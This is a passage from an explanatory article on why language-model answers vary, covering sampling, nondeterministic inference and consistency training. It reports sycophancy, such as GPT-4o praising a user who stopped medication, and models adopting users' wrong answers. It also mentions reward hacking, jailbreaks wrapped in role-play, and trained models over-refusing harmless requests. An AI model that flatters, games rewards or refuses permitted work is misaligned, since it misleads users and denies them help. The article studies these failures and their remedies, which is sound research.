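| No | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| Yes | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| Maybe | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

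Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens. If "No" is about 2.7 times as likely as "Yes" at temperature 1, it is 7.4 times as likely at 0.5.

Real vocabularies contain thousands of very unlikely tokens that can add up to a noticeable chance of nonsense, so most services trim the list before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 1, a top-k of 2 and a top-p of 0.9 would both remove "Maybe". The software then rescales the remaining probabilities and draws one token. In 2025, a compiler fault disrupted token selection in some of Anthropic's Claude models.

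The order of these steps can change the answer. Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values* describes trimming by top-k, then by top-p, and applying the temperature last. With a top-p of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.5, that order keeps both "No" and "Yes", and the model answers "Yes" 12% of the time. Software that applied the temperature first would keep only "No", so a customer who copies settings from one provider to another may get different behaviour.

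The random draw is fairly easy to make repeatable, because computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, does this. SGLang uses the seed to generate noise for each token, adds the noise to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with its softmax probability. The same scores and seed always produce the same token, even at a high temperature, but the scores themselves are harder to reproduce.

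### Why temperature zero isn't enough

At temperature zero, the software picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, so the answer changes only if the scores do. The scores can change because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers.

Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format commonly used for language models, can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078, between 1 and 2. The total a chip gets when it adds 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 therefore depends on the order. If it starts with 1 + 0.0016, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds back to 1 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the 0.0078 gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), later published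 as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, uses these numbers as an example.

Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes their explanation and argues that it is incomplete. A graphics chip (GPU) that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gets identical results, even though its cores work in parallel. Standard serving software avoids operations in which the order depends on which core finishes first.

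The batch, the group of requests that the chip processes together, does change. In a large batch, each core can add up all of one request's numbers. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines their partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. The ibuprofen answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although nothing from their conversations enters it.

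Reusing saved calculations has a similar effect. Services often store calculations for text they have already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that a model groups its sums differently when it processes 150 tokens at once than when it processes 100 and then generates 50 more.

In one of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons, such errors changed which of two closely matched tokens was more likely. The model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another.

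In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) show how abruptly the rest of an answer diverges after such a switch. They ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again under normal traffic, generating 512 tokens per request in each run. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

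### How much the answers change

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, and many differences of this kind will be as harmless.

Some differences change the substance of an answer. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero, varying the load by sending 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, or all at once. With SGLang's standard settings, the text changed on 790 problems for a Qwen3 model and on 484 for Llama 3.1 70B. The final answer changed on 33 problems (2.5%) for Qwen3 and 16 (1.2%) for Llama. Accuracy changed by only about 0.3 percentage points for either model, so most of these changes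 must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

Long reasoning gives errors more chances to grow. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. At temperature zero, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The length of its answer to a typical problem varied by about 9,000 tokens, compared with about 200 for a Qwen model of the same size that doesn't reason at length. The variation in accuracy looks large partly because the competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three of them. On a set of 500 maths problems, the reasoning model's accuracy varied by about 1 point.

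Greater precision removed most of this variation. With bfloat16, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers to the 500 problems diverged at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. But 32-bit arithmetic takes about twice the memory and time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before using them. It needs 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version and keeps divergence below 3.4%, though near-ties between tokens can still flip.

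In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) measured the variation a customer might see by sending each prompt 20 or 30 times to GPT-4o mini, through OpenAI's API, and to a locally run Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature zero, the number of distinct texts was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama. A perfectly repeatable model would score 3% to 5%, because its single answer still counts as one distinct text. At temperature 0.7, both models scored about 99%.

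Nicholson's figures count any difference in wording, so they don't measure how often the advice changed. Batching doesn't easily explain the Llama result, because that model processed one request at a time with fixed seeds on a single GPU.

### Batch-invariant computation

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make each operation batch-invariant, meaning that it adds up a request's numbers in the same order however many other requests share the batch. Only three kinds of operation in a typical model involve long sums and so need changing: normalisation (which rescales the numbers between layers), matrix multiplication, and attention (which lets the model draw on earlier tokens).

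For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use one fixed procedure for every batch size, which reduces speed by about 20%. Attention is harder because long conversations must be split among cores. Ordinary software calculates a number of pieces and divides the text evenly, so 1,000 stored tokens might become four pieces of 250 in one batch and a different number of pieces in the next. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size instead, so it always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

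With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on one GPU, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention.

The method doesn't make answers match across hardware, because another type of GPU may round differently, even though it rounds consistently itself. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, a system that aims to produce identical results on different types of GPU by using only a standardised multiply-and-add operation. Large providers that spread traffic over several types of chip would need something similar to promise the same answer on all of them.

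### What determinism costs

SGLang added a deterministic mode the same month. Before the change, one of LMSYS's tests produced up to 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials, and afterwards every test produced only one. The average slowdown was 34%, and LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Gond and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, pointed out that a single request for a deterministic answer slows its whole batch, because every request in the batch must then use the slower method. SGLang generated 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests running together, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer.

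LLM-42 generates text at full speed, then recomputes each deterministic request's latest tokens in blocks of a fixed size. It releases the tokens that match and regenerates the text from the first mismatch. In the test with 11 requests, it generated 911 tokens per second. More than half of requests never needed a correction. But the checking takes a lot of compute when every request has to be deterministic. *CoRun* (2026), which pads batches to a fixed shape instead, reports better results than LLM-42 in that case.

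Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, has the best recent speed figures for making every request deterministic. Many fast procedures already add numbers in a fixed order, and the batch affects the result only by changing which of them the software chooses. Detent finds the few choices that depend on the batch, six for Llama 3.1 70B and nine for the Qwen3 model, and locks them before the service starts. Averaged over several workloads, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software. The built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used open-source server, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The worst slowdowns came partly from tests in which requests arrived faster than the server could answer them.

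Detent's speed depends on tuning, which takes 10 to 20 minutes for each kind of traffic. In the worst case, Detent took more than four times as long to process long documents with settings tuned for short chats as it did with the right settings. New settings can also change the answers, so a provider that retunes for speed can no longer count on reproducing its earlier output exactly. Still, if Detent performs as well in other companies' systems, speed will be a weak reason not to offer deterministic answers.

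### What providers promise in 2026

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can turn determinism on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page describes a mode that makes output independent of the batch's size and order. It works on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and its developers have tested it on models as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The mode is still in beta, is off by default and may slow the service down. SGLang's *Deterministic inference* page describes a similar optional mode. It supports seeds, so a developer can collect several different answers to one prompt and reproduce each later.

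The large commercial APIs promise much less:

- OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers a seed and a "fingerprint" that identifies the configuration behind each answer. When both match, outputs will "mostly be identical". A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in its older chat interface and left it out of the newer one.
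- Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match.
- Google Cloud describes its seed as a best effort and does not guarantee deterministic output.
- Anthropic warned users of earlier Claude models that temperature zero would not be fully deterministic. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 don't accept the setting at all. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, they return an error if a request changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default.

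A pharmacy that needs exact repeatability would therefore have to run an open-weight model itself or find a host that has turned on the deterministic mode. If it uses Opus 5, it can't even turn off the deliberate randomness.

### What repeatable answers are good for

Repeatability is most useful to people who investigate failures. If a customer complains about a dangerous answer, the developer can reproduce it by rerunning the request, then change one part of the service at a time to find the cause. Test results before an update also become easier to interpret, because any difference between the old and new versions must come from the update. An auditor could rerun a logged request to confirm that the company's model produced the recorded answer. The rerun requires the exact request, weights, software settings and type of hardware, so for a closed model it is possible only with the company's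 cooperation.

Determinism can also make reinforcement learning more stable. During training, one program generates answers and another uses them to update the model, and because of rounding differences, the two can calculate different probabilities for the same token. Xin and colleagues tested a training recipe known to collapse in bfloat16. The model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with standard software, but rose to 0.843 when the two programs' probabilities matched exactly.

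The benefit is smaller for ordinary users. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer to a question about medicines a 55% probability and the right one 45%, and the first token decides which it gives. At temperature 1, just over half of users get the wrong answer. At temperature zero with deterministic serving, all of them do, though none would if the probabilities were reversed. Determinism also hides the model's uncertainty, because repeated answers no longer differ, and differences between them can be a sign of error.

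A fixed seed can repeat an unlucky draw in the same way. SGLang's deterministic mode uses seed 42 unless the operator chooses another. If the assistant has a 10% chance of approving the ibuprofen and seed 42 selects that answer, everyone who sends the identical request will get that approval.

Few customers send identical requests. A different greeting, an earlier message or a date in the system prompt makes a new input, and deterministic serving doesn't guarantee that the new answer will resemble the old one. In Nicholson's tests at temperature zero, rewording the prompts raised the share of distinct texts from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama. To give the same advice to customers who ask "Can I take ibuprofen?" and "It's fine to take ibuprofen, right?", the developer has to change the model's scores.

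## Fine-tuning models to behave more consistently

Fine-tuning changes a model's scores by adjusting the weights that produce them. Developers can give the model example answers to imitate, train it on preferences between pairs of answers, or reward answers that a grader rates highly. Any of these methods can make the pharmacy assistant give a caution instead of a go-ahead, but they differ in how they affect the variation in its answers.

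### How each kind of training affects the spread of answers

In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies an answer y to a prompt x, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Fine-tuning lowers the loss by raising the probability the model gives to each token of the example answers, so the mix of answers the model produces moves towards the mix in the examples. If every example about ibuprofen advises caution, the model will nearly always advise caution too. Careless examples, however, can train the model to vary from run to run. If the writers disagreed and a tenth of the examples give a go-ahead, a model that fits them perfectly will give a go-ahead on a tenth of runs.

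Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. In theory, both lead to the same result:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × exp(r(y) / β)

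Here r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the old model. Suppose the assistant advises caution 60% of the time, and caution earns 1 more unit of reward than a go-ahead. Training raises that share to 92% with β at 0.5, and to more than 99.99% with β at 0.1. Preference training therefore works a little like lowering the temperature, except that it concentrates the output on the answers raters preferred.

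Fine-tuning a model against a reward model trained on human ratings can be a problem if the raters preferred answers that agreed with them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions to which the user had added a wrong answer. On a general-knowledge test, they switched to the user's answer on 22% to 55% of the questions they otherwise judged correctly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a formal result that optimising against a learned reward can amplify such biases.

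Reinforcement learning against a grader starts from the model's own attempts. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one prompt, the grader scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If three of four drafts advise caution and score 1, and the fourth gives a go-ahead and scores 0, each cautious draft gets an advantage of +0.58 and the go-ahead gets −1.73. Training then makes the first three more likely and the fourth less likely. If all four get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so the method described in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) needs varied samples. Training gradually removes this variation, but only in qualities that affect the score.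 If the grader checks only for a caution, the wording can still vary.

### Consistency training

A developer could use any of these methods on leading questions, but someone would have to write or grade the answers. In consistency training, the answers come from the model itself. The developer assumes that the model behaves well when a prompt contains nothing distracting, and trains it to behave the same way when distracting content is added. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares a version that works on the model's output with one that works on its internal state.

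The output version, bias-augmented consistency training, comes from earlier work by James Chua and colleagues. For the pharmacy assistant, it would go as follows:

1. The developer asks the model a clean question, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?", and saves its answer, "No, check with your pharmacist first."
2. The developer adds an irrelevant cue to make a wrapped prompt: "I'm sure it's fine. Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?"
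3. Training pushes the model to give the saved answer to the wrapped prompt.

The loss is the one for imitation, with the model's own clean answer as the example:

L_output(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where y comes from p_θ₀(· | clean prompt)

θ₀ stands for the weights before training and θ for the weights being trained. Suppose the model starts its answer with "No" 90% of the time on the clean prompt but only 30% of the time on the wrapped one. That first token adds −ln 0.3, or 1.20, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 90%, it adds only 0.11.

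The method doesn't necessarily reduce run-to-run variation. If the saved answers are random samples, the loss is lowest when the model's answers to the wrapped prompt have the same distribution as its answers to the clean one. After perfect training, an assistant that gives a go-ahead to 10% of neutral customers would also give it to 10% of confident ones.

The activation version never uses an answer. As a model reads a prompt, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation consistency training pulls the activations on the wrapped prompt towards those that the original model had on the clean one:

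L_activation(θ) = average over t and l of ‖h_θ,t,l(wrapped prompt) − h_θ₀,t,l(clean prompt)‖²

Here h is the list of activations at token t and layer l. If each list had only two numbers, (0.3, 0.4) on the wrapped prompt and (0.8, −0.2) on the clean one, the squared distance would be 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. The clean activations come from the original weights and stay fixed as a target. But training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so how it handles clean prompts can change too. Irpan and colleagues compared only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position had made the model behave erratically. In the ibuprofen example, those tokens are the whole question, from "Can" to the question mark.

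Before training a model this way, researchers tested the idea by copying activations from clean prompts into a small Gemma model while it read the wrapped versions. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations of a single middle layer raised this to only 65%, so the user's opinion must affect the answer through many layers.

### Results on Gemma and Gemini

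Irpan and colleagues trained four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off. They took the training prompts from three sets of multiple-choice and reasoning questions and added a user's preference for a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, once with a wrong suggestion in each question and once without. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer, with its accuracy on the unmodified exam in brackets.

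| Model | Before training | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% (61.0%) | 61.7% (61.6%) | 64.0% (58.6%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 80.0% (78.7%) | 82.4% (77.7%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% (65.9%) | 74.0% (66.0%) | 73.3% (66.5%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 80.1% (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 89.2% (89.1%) | 86.7% (87.8%) |

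The Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 points with little change in accuracy. Flash, the only commercial model of the five, gained 3 points from output training, and its gain from activation training was within the margin of error. But Flash had less room to improve, and output training removed 23% of its failures, not far below the 25% to 36% for the Gemma models.

The source of the example answers mattered a lot. Training Flash on answers written by the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its exam accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. DPO made Flash more sycophantic, and it avoided the wrong answer only 73.0% of the time. The DPO training used Flash's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred answer and its answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one.

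The same methods can train a model to refuse a harmful request when someone wraps it in a story or role-play (a jailbreak), but the side effects were larger here. Output training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but Flash also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one test and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. Those tests are small, with 86 and 105 requests, and every request was chosen to be confusing, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Activation training stopped far fewer jailbreaks than output training, but the model answered more of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce these refusals, but they didn't try it. From reading the refusals, they also suspect that output training makes a model's wording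 less varied.

### Training on the model's own attempts

Saved answers have a weakness. The model practises continuing good answers, whereas a customer may get one that has already started badly. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model answer the wrapped prompt itself. A frozen copy that sees the clean prompt then scores every token of that answer:

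δₜ = log p_θ(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p_θ₀(yₜ | clean prompt, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the assistant begins its reply to the confident customer with "Yes", a word to which it assigned a probability of 60%, while the frozen copy assigns "Yes" only 8% when given the neutral question. Then δ is ln(0.60/0.08), or about 2, and training makes "Yes" less likely. This loss penalises answers that the frozen copy would rarely give more heavily than it penalises a loss of variety, so it may narrow the range of answers more than imitation does.

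Across three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, this method reduced how often the models repeated the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for training on saved answers. In one OpenAI open-weight model, training on saved answers to reduce sycophancy also lowered scores on science, instruction-following and maths tests by 15 to 35 points, while this method kept them within about 7 points of the original. However, this method needs more computation because the model has to write new answers throughout training.

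Han and colleagues also used the method in reverse, to make a model mention a safety fact without a reminder. The frozen copy's system prompt included a warning that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the model in training was given only a parent's request for a snack recipe. The method worked better than training on saved answers for two of three models and equally well for the third. When a developer's customers write their own system prompts, this training could keep a safety rule in effect even if a customer leaves it out.

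### Agreement across rewordings and turns

Other researchers have trained models to answer consistently without using a clean prompt as a reference. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) rewarded a small Llama model for keeping the information content of its answers stable across a group of differently worded versions of a request. One pair of prompts asked which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI and differed only in "I am a boy" or "I am a girl". They report less variation after training, but they measure information content with entropy, which reflects how much information an answer carries. Two answers could therefore score alike and still recommend different colleges.

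A reward for even treatment can also teach a model to be equally unhelpful to everyone. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to treat paired political topics, such as gun control and gun rights, alike. Rewarding balance alone pushed the model towards hedging and refusals, so they multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, and a balanced but unhelpful answer earned no reward. Balance rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%, compared with 38.0% and 76.3% for GPT-5.5. A different model judged the final test, but the training reward and the test used the same list of manipulation techniques, which gave the trained model an advantage over the models it was compared with.

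Training a model for long conversations requires long examples. *TurnWise* (2026) builds them from single questions by adding related queries and rephrased requests, so that each conversation has two to eight user turns. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes training a model to hold its position through five turns of pressure. Each conversation becomes five examples, one ending at each user turn. The assistant's earlier replies in these examples always keep the same position, because a history of changing answers would teach the model to change its own. A common measure of success is the "Turn of Flip", which *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) explains as the turn at which a model abandons its first position. A late flip is a good result only if the first position was sound.

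### Retraining ChatGPT for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the most detailed public account of such training in a deployed service. On 3 October 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, analysed the model's responses or rated them. OpenAI turned its definitions of good and bad behaviour into detailed guides, which it used to train and grade the model.

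It measured the change by estimating how often answers in live traffic fell short of the guides, running automated tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each topic, and having clinicians rate about 1,800 answers.

| Topic | Fall in bad answers, live traffic | Good answers on the hard test, August and October | Fall in bad answers against GPT-4o, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
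| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The hard test on psychosis and mania implies that bad answers fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, far more than the clinicians found. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. This partly explains the gap, because such a test gives the old model a low score by design, and even an equally good model with different weak spots would do better on it. The clinicians also compared the October model with GPT-4o, so their figures include any improvement that GPT-5 had already made by August. They agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers.

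The live-traffic figures are closest to what users experienced, but they don't isolate the effect of the training, because OpenAI had also begun to reroute some sensitive conversations to safer models. Only about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so small errors in detecting them can also change the estimates considerably.

OpenAI built a separate test for long conversations from realistic scenarios in which failure was likely, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. The effect on users depends on whether that figure measures individual replies or whole conversations. If 95% of replies were good and failures were independent, only 36% of conversations with 20 replies would be free of bad replies.

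In tests outside OpenAI, Kirgis and colleagues found a reversal in GPT-5's behaviour between August and October that fits the timing of the update and the direction OpenAI reported. Their human graders also found a larger gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o than OpenAI's clinicians did, with 69% less harmful behaviour in ChatGPT and 85% less through the API.

Differences in scoring could explain much of that disagreement. Kirgis and colleagues added up every harmful act in a reply and weighted each by its strength. A reply with one mild fault scores much better on their scale than a reply with three serious ones, but a clinician who can only call each reply desirable or undesirable may reject both. Their conversations also centred on delusions and conspiracies, and they had only 14 for each set-up. The model improved in both sets of results, but neither gives a reliable figure for how much.

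The update slightly reduced factual accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and hallucinations (invented answers) rose from 49% to 52%.

### Entrenched errors and stubborn models

Consistency training teaches a model to copy its own behaviour on the clean prompt, including its mistakes. If the assistant wrongly tells customers who ask a neutral question that ibuprofen is fine, the training will teach it to say the same to a customer who suspects otherwise.

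In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute showed that consistency training can strengthen bad behaviour in models deliberately trained to misbehave. They made some models sycophantic by training them on maths conversations in which the user was always right, after which the models also confirmed wrong answers. Consistency training on activations then raised sycophancy by 18.8 points on average, and only 2 of 20 runs improved. Consistency training on outputs raised it by 10 points, but this could be chance, since 7 of 20 runs improved. The same two methods greatly reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its tests. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens erratic faults and strengthens stable ones such as sycophancy.

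These results don't contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, whose models mostly gave sound answers to clean prompts. In a comparison of Llama models across several kinds of consistency training, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in versions that had never had ordinary instruction training, and hardly changed in those that had. Deployed assistants have normally had this training. The sensible precaution is to check the clean answers and discard the bad ones before training, although this adds work to a method that otherwise needs little. Africa and Mani also recommend testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards.

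Consistency training may teach a model to ignore users who are right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested four methods on two small models. These were output training, activation training, a method that matches the model's attention patterns, and a method from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), which rewards a model for picking the suggested answer as often with the suggestion as without it. All four made the models follow wrong suggestions less, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much, even on questions the models got wrong by themselves. When Gupta and colleagues used an answer key to correct the training targets, the models kept more of the benefit from correct suggestions but also followed more of the wrong ones.

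This is less serious than it looks, because the suggestions were bare statements such as "I believe the answer is B", with no evidence. A model that can't answer correctly on its own can't distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones, so giving both less weight is reasonable unless the user is more likely than the model to be right.

Two other findings are more worrying for a deployed service. The first is that the training put every suggestion before the question, and its effect mostly faded when the suggestion came after the answer options. When the suggestion came at the very end of the prompt, activation training removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. A pharmacy that trained its model only on "I'm sure it's fine. Can I take ibuprofen?" might see little improvement on "Can I take ibuprofen? I'm sure it's fine." Varying the suggestion's position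 in training helped with suggestions at the end of the prompt, but for one model it halved the effect on suggestions at the start. The second finding is that a model can look resistant in tests because it favours one answer. After rate matching, one model answered D on 54% of ordinary questions, which made it look resistant to anyone who suggested A, B or C.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to accept good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used DPO to train four small models to resist pressure. They measured how often the models gave up a right answer under pressure alone, and how often they corrected a wrong one after seeing a relevant reference note. In the worst case, a Llama model on a fact-checking task gave in 33 percentage points less often but also accepted good evidence about 50 points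 less often. On questions about little-known people and things, the same model improved on both measures. Training models to resist pressure and accept evidence together helped, but some conflict between the two skills remained in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

Current commercial models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's conflicting answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same answer came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Opus 5 may just be less likely to change its first answer, and the comparison doesn't show that training against sycophancy caused the difference. But system prompts that told a model to resist the user's opinion also made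 it less likely to accept answers from reliable sources, even though the prompts didn't mention those sources.

The best reply to the objection is to train and test models both to accept correct suggestions and to reject wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues point to reinforcement learning in which the suggestion is right half the time and the model is rewarded for the correct answer either way. Models trained this way still performed as well as before when the suggestion was right. The method needs questions with known answers, which are easier to find for exams than for advice.

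OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to be more sensitive to context where safety requires it, because an ordinary-looking request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. ChatGPT can also use short safety notes from earlier conversations, and OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between everyday chats with and without them.

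For the pharmacy assistant, the wrapped prompts in consistency training should add only details that are irrelevant to the answer, such as the customer's confidence. The training set also needs pairs in which an added fact should change the advice, such as a kidney condition the customer mentioned ten messages earlier.

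## How fine-tuning and model updates can make behaviour less consistent

Because the same weights produce all of a model's answers, fine-tuning the pharmacy assistant to sound friendlier can also change how it responds to dangerous requests. Each training step that makes friendly answers more likely also changes the loss on other answers, such as a refusal to recommend a dangerous dose, by roughly this much:

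change in the refusal's loss ≈ −η × (g_friendly · g_refusal)

Here η is the size of the step, and each g lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases. Suppose the model had only two weights, with g_friendly at (2, 1) and g_refusal at (−1, 1). Their dot product would be −1, so a step of 0.1 would lower the friendly answer's loss by about 0.5 and raise the refusal's loss by about 0.1. If the chance of a refusal had been 90%, it would fall to about 81%. If the training data contains no dangerous requests, nothing in the training corrects the change.

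OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example in ChatGPT. The company had trained its models with a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select, but the reward unintentionally tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, yet as these mentions rose with that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other third appeared in answers to users who weren't using that personality.

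OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Some of its supervised fine-tuning data contained the creatures, and OpenAI thinks that reusing models' answers as training examples helped spread the habit.

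### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A reward can also cause problems by measuring only part of what the developer wants. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* cites a CNN report that ChatGPT replied "I am so proud of you" to a user who said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening.

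OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they seemed to have weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

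An invented example shows how two harmless changes can do harm together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total depends on how much weight the clicks get:

| Weight on clicks | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

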